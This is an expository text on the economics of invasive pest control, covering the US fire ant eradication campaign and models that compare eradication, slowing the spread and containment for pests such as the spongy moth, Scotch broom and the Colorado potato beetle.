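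The ant biologist E. O. Wilson, who grew up near the port in Mobile, called the campaign the "Vietnam of entomology". The comparison fits in one respect, because the government kept escalating while the ants spread.

The campaign's defenders had a serious reply. Francis Mulhern, a senior agriculture official, told the hearing that crews had treated some 130 million acres and that researchers had never seen harm to shellfish in the field. Campbell described a plane dumping its whole load of bait into a small pond, where searchers found no dead animals. Alley (1973), in *The Use of Mirex in Control of the Imported Fire Ant*, lists the argument that the alternatives, heptachlor and dieldrin, would also seriously harm the environment. Eisler acknowledges that most birds can survive large single doses of mirex.

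The EPA answered that poisoned crabs may take days or weeks to die, and that predators or the tide would often remove them first. Its field study would probably have detected mass deaths, but was not designed to count smaller losses. The damage to crab populations is therefore uncertain, although the residues are well documented.

W. R. Poage, a Texas congressman, made the best argument for eradication. He said that treating the land every year would eventually put more mirex into the environment than three treatments followed by none. He was right, provided the three treatments worked, but if they failed, the South would have had the residues, the ants and pressure to spray again.

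### Treating the places people use

After the EPA cancelled mirex, researchers looked for a replacement. Over 23 years the agriculture department tested 7,110 chemicals as possible fire ant baits, according to Williams, and only two reached the market. The second, Amdro, went on sale for lawns and pasture in 1980. Drees and Gold (2003) recount in *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant* that officials had given up on eradicating the ants from the Southeast by the mid-1980s.

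The new aim was to prevent problems in particular places. In the most popular method, the "Two-Step", a landowner spreads bait over the whole area and then treats any troublesome mounds individually. Groundskeepers at a golf course might try to remove every ant from the greens but tolerate some in the rough. Where there are few mounds, Drees and Gold recommend treating only those, to spare the native ants.

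Treating yards for fire ants is routine across the South. About half of Texans did so, according to a 2000 poll cited by Texas A&M AgriLife Extension (2017). Texas A&M AgriLife Extension (2015) advises people who want to clear a site completely to spread bait two to four times a year for at least two or three years as a first attempt. Most farms cannot afford that, so acceptance leaves farmers with less protection than homeowners.

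Fire ants are five to ten times as dense in the United States as in South America, partly because they arrived without most of their natural enemies. Researchers have released several species of phorid fly, which lay eggs inside the ants. Each larva moves into the ant's head, which eventually falls off. The flies kill few ants directly, but ants under attack spend less time looking for food. Researchers have also spread *Thelohania*, a microscopic parasite that makes queens lay fewer eggs and slowly weakens colonies.

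Beginning in 2001, the department tested these enemies together with bait on pastures in five states. *Areawide Suppression of Fire Ants* (Aubuchon and Vander Meer, 2008) reports that in Florida the combination reduced fire ants by an average of 88 per cent, against 71 per cent with insecticide alone, leaving less than half as many ants. The programme kept reductions above 80 per cent for four to five years, but crews reapplied bait whenever numbers recovered, so this was successful suppression rather than lasting removal.

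The natural enemies do much less by themselves. The same researchers attribute a reduction of at least 1 per cent to the flies and one of 33 per cent to the parasite, but the larger figure applies only to infected populations with many queens.

### What living with fire ants costs

The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Areawide Fire Ant Suppression Final Report* gives the most detailed estimate of damage and control costs, $5.65 billion a year. Households account for about 65 per cent of that and agriculture for less than 8 per cent. Campbell had told Congress much the same thing in 1975, when he called the fire ant a "people pest".

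The total is uncertain because it relies on unpublished survey work and includes $845 million for California, where the ants lived only in scattered places. Aubuchon and Vander Meer explain that the California figure assumes the infestation there survives. Much of the total is money people choose to spend on treatment. In the large Texas cities, treatment made up $300 million of an estimated $580 million. Drees and Gold say the exact costs are unknown and cite earlier estimates for the Southeast ranging from half a billion dollars to several billion.

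The projected saving is even less certain. The department estimated that its areawide methods could save about $2.4 billion a year, but it applied the same 41.6 per cent reduction to estimated costs in every state and every sector, from airports to cemeteries. Actual savings are unlikely to be so uniform. The department's estimate for the flies and the parasite already in place was much smaller, at $195 million a year, and it assumed that costs fall in proportion to the number of ants.

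Campbell's $266 million for eradication, roughly $1.1 billion in 2008 dollars, is small compared with the damage. Even if living with the ants costs only a tenth of the department's estimate, or $565 million a year, the present value of that cost at a 5 per cent discount rate is $11.3 billion. An attempt at eradication would then have been worth its price with a 10 per cent chance of success. This overstates the case for trying, because much of the damage came decades later, after the ants had spread further. Still, the price of the bait was never a good reason to accept the ants. The better reasons are that crews were very unlikely to reach every colony, and that failure would have left mirex across the whole South.

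### Containment at the edges

The United States accepts fire ants inside the infested area but tries to stop them from spreading beyond it, using a federal quarantine in place since 1958. The quarantine covers soil, hay, nursery plants and other goods that can carry queens. Robert Vander Meer, who leads the USDA's fire ant research, explains in the Agricultural Research Service's *Fighting a Ferocious Foe* that inspectors check shipments leaving the infested area and send trucks back if they find ants.

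Nobody has measured well how much the quarantine slows the ants. Aubuchon and Vander Meer credit it with limiting the ants' spread, yet the infested area has grown from 26 million acres in 1959 to more than 320 million. As with the ash borer, that growth proves that some insects get past the quarantine, but the quarantine may still slow them. Fire ants often travel in nursery stock, and federal inspectors can regulate nurseries. This gives the quarantine an advantage over the ash borer rules, which could not control campers carrying firewood.

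Outside the main infestation, officials still try to eradicate the ants. After fire ants turned up in California in 1998, several counties began local eradication campaigns, and Jetter, Hamilton and Klotz (2002) estimated the costs and benefits of a public programme to eradicate them statewide. Vander Meer says that north of the main infestation, cold winters stop the ants more effectively than inspectors do, but he expects the limit set by cold to move north as the climate warms.

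## How costs, damage and spread rate set the switching point

American officials gave up on eradicating the ash borer and the fire ant only after their campaigns had failed. Economists have tried to calculate in advance when a planner should change strategy. They look for a *switching point*, which is the size of an invasion (or the value of some other quantity) at which the best strategy changes. Their models are mostly based on the cost of control, the damage the pest does and how fast it spreads.

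Much of this work builds on a model in Alexei Sharov and Andrew Liebhold's 1998 paper, *Bioeconomics of Managing the Spread of Exotic Pest Species with Barrier Zones*. In the model, managers choose how fast the population front advances, and a slower front costs more.

### The best speed for a front

The front advances at v kilometres a year along a strip of forest 1 kilometre wide that extends far ahead of it. C(v) is the yearly cost, per kilometre of front, of holding the front to that speed. It is zero at the unmanaged speed and rises as v falls. D is the yearly damage per infested square kilometre, and a is the discount rate.

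After t years the front has taken vt square kilometres, so the damage that year is Dvt. The present value of all those yearly losses is Dv/a². Control costs C(v) every year, which has a present value of C(v)/a. The total cost of choosing speed v is therefore

C(v)/a + Dv/a²

Slowing the front raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where a small change in speed alters both by the same amount, which gives

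dC/dv = −D/a

D/a is the present value of the damage on one infested square kilometre. Slowing the front by 1 kilometre a year keeps one more square kilometre uninfested each year for every kilometre of front. Managers should keep slowing the front until slowing it by another kilometre a year would cost more than D/a per kilometre of front. Olson's (2006) review, *The Economics of Terrestrial Invasive Species*, multiplies D by the discount rate instead of dividing by it. Division is correct for damage that recurs every year, because a higher discount rate must reduce the present value of future damage.

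If even the first small reduction in the front's speed costs more than D/a, managers should do nothing. If the first reductions cost less than D/a but later ones cost more, they should slow the front until the next reduction would cost more than D/a. If D/a is higher than the cost of clearing a square kilometre of infested land, they should push the front back. Clearing can be justified at a lower D/a when the population is small enough to remove completely, because eradicating it also ends the cost of the barrier and prevents all its future spread.

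Holding the front exactly still is never the best choice on a uniform strip. Each further reduction in speed costs more than the last, and by the time the front has almost stopped, slowing it further costs more per square kilometre than clearing infested land. If managers can justify that expense, they would do better to clear the land behind the front, and if not, to let the front advance slowly.

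A natural bottleneck changes the result. Where the range narrows between two seas, the front is short and moving it either way would lengthen it, so holding it there is cheapest. Officials long did this with the screwworm fly in Panama.

### The spongy moth example

Sharov and Liebhold applied the model to the spongy moth. They put the damage at $380 per square kilometre a year, the cost of clearing infested land at $31,000 per square kilometre, and the speed of unmanaged spread at 21 kilometres a year.

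| | Discount rate 4% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of damage per square kilometre (D/a) | $9,500 | $3,800 |
| Best target spread rate | 3.43 km a year | 4.08 km a year |
| Largest circular infestation worth eradicating | 195 km radius | 45 km radius |
| Deepest infestation worth eradicating behind a straight front | 62 km | 16 km |

The best target speed hardly depends on the discount rate. The rule uses only D/a, the ratio of damage to the discount rate, so cutting the damage estimate from $380 to $152 at 4 per cent would also move the target from 3.43 to 4.08 kilometres a year. The target changes so little because slowing the front further becomes much more expensive at low speeds. Under the rule, slowing it by another kilometre a year costs $3,800 when it moves at 4.08 kilometres a year and $9,500 when it moves at 3.43. If this cost kept rising at the same rate, it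 would pass the $31,000 clearing cost at roughly 2.6 kilometres a year, well before the front stopped.

Both targets are stricter than the national programme's ceiling of 7.8 kilometres a year, although the front has advanced an average of 2.6 kilometres a year. Mating disruption has made control cheaper, so that average does not show that managers overspent.

The limit for eradication is far less stable. A circle with a radius of 195 kilometres covers about 119,000 square kilometres, nearly nineteen times the area of one with a radius of 45 kilometres. Two planners who agreed on every fact about the moth could therefore disagree about whether to eradicate it only because they discounted the future differently.

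At both discount rates, clearing a square kilometre costs more than three times the damage it prevents on that land. That benefit alone would cover the cost only at a discount rate below about 1.2 per cent. Eradicating a small infestation is worthwhile because it also protects all the other land the moth would have reached. As the infestation grows, the area to clear increases faster than the length of the front, and the cost of clearing eventually exceeds the benefit.

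That also explains why the limits are lower for a straight front. A circle with a radius of 195 kilometres has 97.5 square kilometres of infested land behind each kilometre of its edge, half as much as a straight front 195 kilometres deep. A circular front also gets longer as it advances, so leaving it alone costs more.

On these figures, eradicating the moth was no longer economical for the United States by 1939, when the front was about 220 kilometres from Medford. The comparison is rough because the Atlantic cut off much of the circle and control methods have changed.

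### When little clean land is left

The rule assumes that the strip never ends. Real ranges do, and as the front nears the end there is less left to protect. If X kilometres of clean land remain, the present value of the damage at speed v becomes

(Dv/a²) × (1 − e^(−aX/v))

Suppose managers can slow the moth's spread from 21 to 3.43 kilometres a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The table gives the most they should pay per kilometre of front each year until the moth reaches the end of the strip.

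| Clean land ahead of the front | Most worth paying per km of front, per year |
|---|---|
| No end | $167,000 |
| 1,000 km | $137,000 |
| 100 km | $17,700 |
| 20 km | $3,300 |

Slow the Spread has cost less than $5,700 a year per kilometre of front. On these figures, it would be worth continuing until only a few dozen kilometres of uninfested forest remained. An invasion can therefore have two switching points, the first when eradication is no longer worthwhile and the second, later, when slowing the spread is no longer worthwhile either.

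### Why faster spread can favour eradication

If the cost of clearing a square kilometre is fixed, a planner should keep trying to eradicate a fast-spreading pest for longer than a slow-spreading one. The fast pest is harder to catch, but eradicating it prevents more damage.

Olson and Roy (2003), in *The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion*, reach this result by adapting the economics of fishing. A fishery gains from conserving a fast-growing stock because the stock keeps producing fish to catch. An invader's growth only adds damage and control work, so faster growth is a reason to remove it.

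Suppose removing each plant of an invasive weed costs the same this year as next, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. If the weed grows by 20 per cent a year, putting off the work for a year raises its present cost by about 14 per cent (1.20 ÷ 1.05 = 1.14), so eradicating it now is cheaper even if it does hardly any damage in the meantime. If the weed grows by only 3 per cent, waiting a year saves about 2 per cent, and the planner should act now only if a year's damage is greater than this saving.

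But the cost of removing each plant may rise as plants become scarce. Olson and Roy cite evidence that removing the last 1 to 10 per cent of an invasion can cost as much as removing everything before it. If the cost rises enough, the cheapest plan can be to let the population grow, cut it back hard and let it grow again.

Chalak, Pannell and Polyakov (2011), in *Economics of controlling invasive species*, tested the effect of spread rate on a grid of square cells. An infested cell can infest its four neighbours each year. Managers can pay to clear a cell or to protect the border between an infested cell and a clean one. The economists varied both costs and looked for the cheapest plan.

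Cutting the yearly chance of spread from 100 to 20 per cent made eradication the best plan for a smaller range of costs and containment the best plan for a larger one. Slower spread gives managers less to gain from removing the pest and makes it cheaper to contain. In some cases, it also made abandoning control a better plan than containment. However, a smaller cut, from 100 to 80 per cent, made eradication slightly more attractive because the pest became easier to eradicate.

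### When the pest outruns the crews

Chalak and colleagues let managers clear as many cells as they can justify paying for. *Prevention, Eradication, and Containment of Invasive Species*, a 2006 study of Hawaii by Burnett, Kaiser and colleagues, goes further and assumes that the cost of removing a pest does not depend on how fast crews work. In its model, the best way to reduce a population is therefore always to do it all at once. Real agencies, though, have a limited number of trained people, aircraft and dogs.

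A circular infestation with radius x has an edge 2πx kilometres long. If the front moves at v kilometres a year, the infestation gains about 2πxv square kilometres a year. A team that can clear A square kilometres a year can shrink it only if A is larger than that, which means

x < A/(2πv)

Doubling the speed halves the largest radius the team can handle and cuts the area to a quarter.

Suppose a team can clear 1,000 square kilometres a year and the pest spreads at 5 kilometres a year. The largest radius the team can shrink, L, is 1,000 ÷ (2π × 5), or about 31.8 kilometres. If the infestation starts at radius x₀, the time the team needs is

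t = (1/v) × [L × ln(L/(L − x₀)) − x₀]

With a radius of 20 kilometres, the team clears the infestation in 2.3 years. If officials wait two years, the radius reaches 30 kilometres and the same team needs about 12 years. After less than five more months of waiting, the infestation is too big for the team to shrink. The example is optimistic because it assumes that cleared land stays clear and that the infestation doesn't jump ahead and start colonies elsewhere.

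The table keeps the team and the 20-kilometre radius the same and changes only the pest's speed.

| Spread rate | Land gained in a year at the start | Largest radius the team can shrink | Time to eradicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km a year | 314 km² | 63.7 km | 1.6 years |
| 5 km a year | 628 km² | 31.8 km | 2.3 years |
| 7.5 km a year | 942 km² | 21.2 km | 5.4 years |
| 10 km a year | 1,257 km² | 15.9 km | Never |

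Faster spread therefore makes eradication more valuable but also harder. A planner facing a fast pest should spend more on eradicating it while crews can still outpace it, and should give up on eradication once they cannot, unless more crews are available. Slowing the spread may still be worthwhile after that.

In *Optimal Control of Spreading Biological Invasions*, Carrasco, MacLeod and colleagues (2009) built an economic model of a possible invasion of the United Kingdom by the Colorado potato beetle, which they expected to spread at 3.1 kilometres a year. The agency in their model has limited capacity and can reduce the front's speed only by up to a fixed amount. If that amount is more than 3.1 kilometres a year, the infestation shrinks.

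Eradication was the best plan for an infestation with a radius of 30 kilometres if the agency could reduce the front's speed by at least 5 kilometres a year. For a radius of 75 kilometres, the reduction had to be at least 7. These thresholds depend heavily on the model's 20-year horizon. To clear 30 kilometres in 20 years, an agency has to push the front back by 1.5 kilometres a year, which means reducing its natural speed by 4.6. For 75 kilometres the figure is 6.9. The model ignores everything after year 20, so it would not count the savings from an eradication that finished in year 25.

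The agency's limit is also more generous than a fixed team's would be, because the agency has to hire more crews as the front lengthens to keep taking 7 kilometres a year off it. A team of fixed size would lose ground faster as the infestation grew.

In the same model, the agency takes about three years to eradicate the beetle from a starting radius of 20 kilometres in the middle of its potential range. Control costs and damage total £164,000. Carrasco and colleagues then raised the speed of spread to 50 kilometres a year, the beetle's historical rate in Europe, and left the maximum reduction at 10 kilometres a year. Eradication was no longer possible, and the total rose to £41 million.

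Their agency also spends either as much as it can or nothing, because each extra kilometre a year by which it slows the spread is assumed to cost the same. If the first is worth paying for, so are the rest. In Sharov and Liebhold's model, each extra kilometre costs more than the last, so managers slow the front only partway. Anyone applying these models therefore needs evidence on how costs rise, which an agency can get only by running the programme at different intensities.

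### Two switching points for a weed

Cacho, Wise and colleagues (2004), in *Weed Invasions*, calculated both switching points for Scotch broom in Australian parkland, comparing eradication, holding the weed's front still and doing nothing. They did not plot the value of slowing the spread, so their results do not contradict Sharov and Liebhold's finding that stopping the front is never the best option when all spread rates are considered.

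In their model, searching and treating a hectare takes 80 hours of labour and A$720 of herbicide, about A$3,500 in total before return visits for buried seed. They value clean land at A$120 a hectare per year, which has a present value of A$2,000 at their 6 per cent discount rate. As with the spongy moth, clearing a hectare costs more than the land is worth to the planner, so eradication pays only by preventing further spread.

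If the weed spread at 4 kilometres a year and its seed lasted 7 years, eradication was the best plan for infestations up to about 18,800 hectares. If the seed lasted 20 years, the limit fell to 5,400 hectares. For a weed spreading at only 0.1 kilometres a year, the limits were about 40 hectares with 7-year seed and 5 hectares with 20-year seed. Faster spread raised the limit only up to a point. With seed that lasted 6 years, the limit peaked at about 24,000 hectares, at around 2.5 kilometres a year. It then fell because a faster weed needs a wider barrier, at least as wide as the distance it can spread in a year, while the damage cannot exceed the loss of the whole park.

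For the fastest-spreading weeds with short-lived seed, the two switching points fell at the same infestation size. A planner should eradicate such a weed below that size and do nothing above it, so the invasion curve, which puts a containment stage in between, is a poor guide.

Cacho and colleagues also varied the land value and the discount rate in the case of a weed that spreads 1 kilometre a year and has seed that lasts 20 years. The figures below leave out herbicide and assume 80 hours of labour a hectare.

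| Yearly value of clean land per hectare | Eradicate up to (6%) | Contain up to (6%) | Eradicate up to (10%) | Contain up to (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$30 | 661 ha | 707 ha | 113 ha | 113 ha |
| A$60 | 661 ha | 5,809 ha | 227 ha | 962 ha |
| A$120 | 707 ha | 57,256 ha | 227 ha | 9,852 ha |
| A$180 | 755 ha | 212,372 ha | 254 ha | 51,875 ha |

At a discount rate of 6 per cent, a sixfold increase in land value barely changes the limit for eradication but raises the limit for containment three-hundredfold. The value placed on a park therefore mostly affects the decision about when to stop containing the weed. The limit for eradication depends much more on the discount rate and on how long the seed lasts. It is also very small. An infestation of 707 hectares has a radius of 1.5 kilometres, which this weed would reach within about eighteen months of starting to spread.

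Cacho and Hester (2013) turned a model of this kind into a spreadsheet for Australian officials. It uses the spread rate, damage and cost of control entered by the user to compare eradication, containment and doing nothing. They tried it on Siam weed, a fast-growing shrub in Queensland, and on the European house borer, a beetle that attacks dry pine timber around Perth. They also advised agencies on what data to record during future campaigns, because the spreadsheet's results depend on the accuracy of its inputs.

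CEBRA, a biosecurity research centre at the University of Melbourne, has since worked on a newer tool for judging whether eradication is feasible. Its final report reviews two existing tools, one in Excel and one on the web, and presents a prototype.

### Damage that happens once or cannot be undone

Sharov and Liebhold treat damage as a steady yearly cost that ends when managers clear the land. That suits the spongy moth's repeated outbreaks, but the emerald ash borer does most of its damage once. If each newly infested square kilometre brings a single loss of K and nothing afterwards, the same steps give

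dC/dv = −K

The discount rate does not affect the decision on an endless strip. A front moving at constant speed causes the same loss there every year, so managers can compare this year's control bill with this year's loss. The rate does matter when the strip has an end, because slowing the front then only postpones the losses there.

Some losses are permanent, and Burnett and colleagues think these include the most expensive changes in most, if not all, invasions. The brown tree snake wiped out 10 of the 13 bird species they counted on Guam, and removing the snakes would not by itself bring the birds back. If a new infestation causes both yearly damage D and a permanent loss K, managers should slow the front until slowing it by another kilometre a year would cost D/a + K. For the spongy moth at a 10 per cent discount rate, a permanent loss of $5,700 per square kilometre would lower the best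 target from 4.08 to 3.43 kilometres a year, the same target as at a 4 per cent rate with no permanent loss.

Permanent loss also weakens the argument that stopping the front is never best. Protecting clean land saves both D/a and K, while clearing infested land recovers only D/a. If K is large enough, managers can justify paying for the last bit of slowing needed to stop the front, but not for clearing the land behind it. They should then hold the front in place, even without a bottleneck.

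### How well planners know the costs

A small change in the price of control can change the strategy. Sharov and Liebhold's clearing cost of $31,000 per square kilometre is close to Indiana's price for two sprayings of Btk. Mating disruption costs only about $1,760 at Indiana's price, but it cannot clear dense infestations. If it could, pushing the front back would pay at both discount rates. A similarly cheap way to clear dense infestations of another pest could move the switching point a long way.

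The potato beetle model shows how easily a cost estimate can go wrong. Carrasco and colleagues put the cost of removing the beetle at £119 per square kilometre, based on a campaign in Kent in 1976–77. The campaign cost £102,070 in 2005 prices and covered the land within 1.6 kilometres of an infested field. That is about 8 square kilometres, so the campaign cost about £12,700 per square kilometre. Multiplying this by the share of England and Wales planted with potatoes, just under 1 per cent, gives £119. This adjustment is right only if all the land covered in Kent was planted with potatoes.

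The error could reverse the advice. In the model, it is best to leave the beetle uncontrolled if its yearly damage is less than 4 per cent of the removal cost. The damage is about £50 per square kilometre, so control is no longer the best plan once removal costs more than about £1,260. The true cost would exceed that if potatoes covered less than about a tenth of the treated land in Kent.

### When the size of the invasion is uncertain

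Most of these models assume that the planner knows how large the invasion is. *Contain or eradicate?* drops that assumption for *Acacia paradoxa*, an Australian shrub on Table Mountain in South Africa. If managers know the extent, eradication is worth attempting for invasions of up to 777 hectares. If they know it poorly, they should attempt it only when their estimate is 296 hectares or less. The estimate was 310 hectares, between the two limits, so a better survey could change the decision. The study also calculates when such a survey is worth paying for.

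Carrasco, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal and robust control of invasive alien species spreading in homogeneous landscapes*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about the potato beetle. Where eradication was the best plan on known figures, it remained the safest choice under severe uncertainty, even if it was likely only to slow the beetle. The difference is probably that a failed attempt to eradicate the beetle still pushes back or slows its front, whereas an attempt that fails because most of a shrub lies outside the searched area may achieve very little for the money. This supports attempting eradication under uncertainty if the work along the edge would be useful anyway, as it is against Australia's fire ants.

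Uncertain control especially weakens the case for containment. When Chalak and colleagues cut the yearly chance of border control working from 100 to 80 per cent, containment was no longer the best plan at any cost they tried. A single infested cell in the middle of the grid has four borders. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding each year, the chance that all four hold is 41 per cent over one year and about 1 per cent over five. Eradication with a 20 per cent chance of success was never the best plan either. The later journal version, *Economics of controlling invasive species* (2017), found that containment with leaky borders could still be worthwhile for a while in some cases.

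*Optimal control of an invasive species using a reaction-diffusion model* (2017) compared several models of how a species might grow and disperse. In some of these models, managers could not hold a containment area with existing methods. A manager who plans for the best case would spread control over as many places as possible, hoping to eliminate the species from some of them. Managers who agree on the evidence may therefore choose different plans if they differ in how much risk they will take.

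Weather can also help or hinder a plan. Olson recounts that a hurricane in 1938 blew spongy moths across the barrier zone along the Hudson. Hurricanes in 2004 and 2005 helped spread citrus canker, a bacterial disease, so far through Florida that the agriculture department abandoned an eradication campaign it had begun in 1996. In Britain, an unusual number of harsh winters helped trappers eradicate the nutria, a large South American rodent.

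In a 2002 paper that Olson summarises, he and Roy modelled an invasion that grows at a different random rate each year. They found that the weather producing the slowest growth is critical in deciding whether eradication is the best plan. A plausible reason is that waiting costs least when growth is slow, so a planner who would eradicate even then would also do so in faster years. An average spread rate could hide this effect, which is a reason to record how much the rate varies.

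### More than one decision-maker

All these calculations assume a single planner who counts everyone's costs, but invasions cross borders, and each government tends to count only the damage on its own side. Suppose the spongy moth's front is 100 kilometres from a state's far border, with another 900 kilometres of uninfested forest beyond it. On the figures above, the state should pay at most $17,700 a year per kilometre of front to protect its own land, while a national planner should pay up to $137,000. If each state paid only to protect its own land, spending would fall as the front neared each border, just when the neighbouring state had the most to gain. Slow the Spread partly avoids this because the federal government pays about three-quarters of its costs.

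Neighbours can also undo each other's work. Olson describes a model of a nuisance species living on two adjoining properties. When one owner reduces the population, more animals move in from next door. The more readily the animals move, the less control is worth doing and the larger both populations become.

The last assumption concerns what happens after eradication. Olson and Roy assume that a pest never returns once managers have removed it. Burnett and colleagues add the cost of keeping it out. If a government spends y a year on prevention, the yearly chance of a new arrival is p, and removing each arrival costs E, the present value of staying free of the pest is

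[(1 + a)y + pE]/a

Keeping a pest out after eradication costs $62 million at a 5 per cent discount rate, if prevention costs $2 million a year and there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a new arrival that costs $10 million to remove. A planner should add that sum to the price of eradication before comparing it with slowing the spread. If a pest arrives often, as fire ants do in Australian ports, the added cost means eradication stops being worthwhile at a smaller infestation size. Containment would carry some of the same cost, because the pest can also arrive again beyond the barrier, so only the difference between the two options' re-arrival costs should affect the choice.

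## Whether containment is easier than eradication

In *Managing breaches of containment and eradication of invasive plant populations* (2015), Fletcher, Westcott and colleagues think containment is often no easier than eradication. The traits that defeat eradication usually defeat containment too. A barrier, like an eradication campaign, will fail if crews can't find a plant before it seeds, or if its seed travels further than they search. Yet agencies usually fall back on containment when eradication fails, because they assume it is easier. By the paper's count, 18 of the 20 national plans that Australia released in 2000 for its most serious weeds mentioned containment, and a 2012 revision added it to the other two.

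### A few years everywhere or for ever at the edge

Fletcher and colleagues model a weed that occupies a circle of radius r, surrounded by a buffer of width d where its seed lands. Crews who want to eradicate it must search the circle and the buffer for s years, until the last buried seed has died. Crews who want to contain it search only the buffer, but they can never stop. If searching a square metre costs c a year and the discount rate is a, the present values are

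Eradication: cπ(r + d)² × [1 − (1 + a)^(−s)]/a

Containment: cπ[(r + d)² − r²]/a

The two are equal at a radius of

r* = d/[(1 + a)^(s/2) − 1]

Eradication is cheaper than containment when the infestation's radius is below r*. For a weed with a 100-metre buffer and seed that lasts five years, r* is about 770 metres at a 5 per cent discount rate. At a radius of 700 metres, eradication means searching 201 hectares a year for five years, while containment means searching 47 hectares a year for ever, and eradication costs about 8 per cent less.

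| Life of buried seed | r* at a 5% discount rate | r* at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 buffer widths | 10 buffer widths |
| 5 years | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 years | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 years | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Because r* is proportional to d, a weed whose seed travels twice as far must occupy a circle twice as wide before containment becomes cheaper than eradication. Long-distance movement therefore weakens the case for containment even more than the case for eradication. Containment is worthwhile for large infestations of weeds that spread over short distances and have long-lived seed. Both strategies can suit the same weed. For example, reviewers of a campaign against lion's tail in a Queensland national park advised eradicating some of the smaller patches and containing the larger ones.

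The model leaves out the option of doing nothing and the damage that a contained weed continues to do. Including that damage would favour eradication. The model also assumes that every square metre costs the same to manage, which is reasonable for a weed if most of the cost comes from walking the ground, but badly wrong for the spongy moth. Clearing a square kilometre of infested forest cost $31,000 on Sharov and Liebhold's figures, while Slow the Spread spends less than $60 a year per square kilometre of its action area. This difference moves the switching point a long way towards containment.

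### After an escape

Fletcher and colleagues then ask what a manager should do when an eradication campaign suffers one unexpected setback. They count only future costs.

| Setback | What eradication now requires | Switch to containment? |
|---|---|---|
| A plant seeds inside the occupied circle | Restarting the s-year count | No |
| A plant seeds in the buffer | A larger circle and a restarted count | Yes, if the costs were already close |
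| Seed from a missed plant in the buffer lands beyond it, but crews remove the seedlings | A larger circle and a restarted count | Yes, if the costs were already close |
| Seed travels further than expected, but crews remove the seedlings | A wider buffer | No |
| A plant seeds just outside the buffer | A much larger circle and a restarted count | Yes, if the costs were already close |
| A plant seeds far away | A second eradication there | No |

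When a plant seeds inside the circle, the manager faces the same choice as on the first day, and eradication is still cheaper. That reasoning is sound for a single accident but not for repeated ones. After each accident, another five-year attempt looks cheaper than a permanent barrier, so the manager can go on restarting for decades.

Suppose each five-year attempt to eradicate the weed above has the same chance of success, and managers try again whenever they fail. With a radius of 700 metres, eradication beats containment only if each attempt has about a 90 per cent chance of working, but with a radius of 200 metres, 22 per cent is enough. Both figures are biased towards containment because they assume the barrier never leaks.

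Real barriers leak because seeds and insects occasionally travel much further than usual. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* concludes that containment therefore generally requires the ability to eradicate the weed locally, and that many infestations are no easier to contain than to eradicate. In Australia, the fire ant nests at Murwillumbah and Wardell, across the New South Wales border, had to be eradicated whether the main campaign near Brisbane was trying to eliminate the ants or only contain them, so the nests were not in themselves a reason to switch strategy. Treating land up to 30 kilometres from each infestation, the furthest a queen may fly, instead of 10 would make containment more expensive relative to eradication.

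Crayfish are hard to eradicate and to contain for much the same reasons. They hide in burrows, and traps catch some sizes more easily than others, according to *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*.

Parthenium, a fast-maturing weed, is one exception. A study summarised by EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, rated it as hard to eradicate but moderately feasible to contain. Parthenium can set long-lived seed within four weeks, so crews struggle to kill the plants before they seed. But people cause most of the spread, and officials can regulate people without finding every plant. Floods also carry the seed, which is one reason the rating is only moderate.

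Panetta and Cacho (2012), in *Beyond fecundity control*, found very little guidance on how to tell whether a weed can be contained. They also found that when money is short, crews may do best to spend some of it reducing seed production inside the occupied area, so that fewer seeds reach the barrier.

### How hard to look

Both strategies depend on finding young colonies. Setting more traps costs more each year, but it reveals colonies while they are still small and cheap to treat. In *To sample or eradicate?*, Bogich and colleagues modelled this trade-off for isolated spongy moth colonies. They looked for the trap density that minimises the combined cost of trapping and eradication, given that managers must find and eliminate every colony by the end of the programme. In any programme longer than a year, managers save money by searching and treating as they go instead of waiting until the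 end.

The best trap density depends mostly on how fast the colonies grow. Managers need the most traps for colonies that grow at a moderate rate, because these become expensive before they become easy to detect. Fewer traps are enough for very slow colonies, which stay so small that finding them late costs little, and for very fast ones, which soon become easy to detect.

Trap densities in two US states were far above the model's optimum. Bogich and colleagues suggest that managers may dislike risk. The managers may also be right to set extra traps, because the model assumes they eventually find every colony and so doesn't account for one that escapes and starts others.

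Whether a wider trapping grid saves money depends on how many colonies start each year and how dense they grow before managers find them. In a rough calculation with Slow the Spread's prices, widening the grid from 2 kilometres to 3 saves about $14 a year per square kilometre, or $140,000 over 10,000 square kilometres. Suppose managers then discover each colony when it covers 9 square kilometres instead of 4, the areas served by one trap on each grid. Treating the extra land with mating disruption costs about $8,800 per colony, so the wider grid is cheaper if fewer than 16 colonies a year start in the 10,000 square kilometres. If the delay lets each colony grow dense enough to need Btk, the extra cost is about $131,000 per colony, and the wider grid is cheaper only if no more than about one colony a year starts there.

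### The three insects compared

| | Spongy moth | Emerald ash borer | Red imported fire ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of finding | Pheromone traps catch males from very sparse colonies | No long-range lure, and colonies usually grow for four years or more before trees visibly decline | Mounds are easy to see, but new queens seal themselves underground |
| Movement without people | Females cannot fly; caterpillars drift up to about 100 metres | Probably a mile or two of flight, though APHIS thinks a few go much further | New queens usually fly 1 to 12 miles |
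| Jumps with people | Egg masses on trailers, garden furniture and nursery stock | Firewood and logs | Nursery plants, soil and hay |
| Cost of treatment | $7.11 an acre for mating disruption, $106 for Btk | About $28 a tree for felling | A$155 a hectare in Australia |
| Harm from treatment | Mating disruption affects only the moth; Btk kills other caterpillars | Felling destroys the ash | Mirex built up in wildlife; newer baits can kill native ants |
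| Speed of damage | Trees may die after several years of heavy leaf loss | Trees usually die within two to four years | Colonies have workers after about a month, and harm grows with their numbers |

The United States slowed the spongy moth after failing to eradicate it, but this is weak evidence against Fletcher and colleagues because the two efforts used different tools. Before chemists synthesised the moth's pheromone, both the eradication campaign in Massachusetts and the barrier zones of 1923 and 1953 failed. Pheromone traps then improved detection, which helped agencies both slow the front and eradicate colonies as large as the one in Oregon. Agencies still cannot eradicate the moth from the whole country because it occupies so much land, which is the one obstacle that containment avoids.

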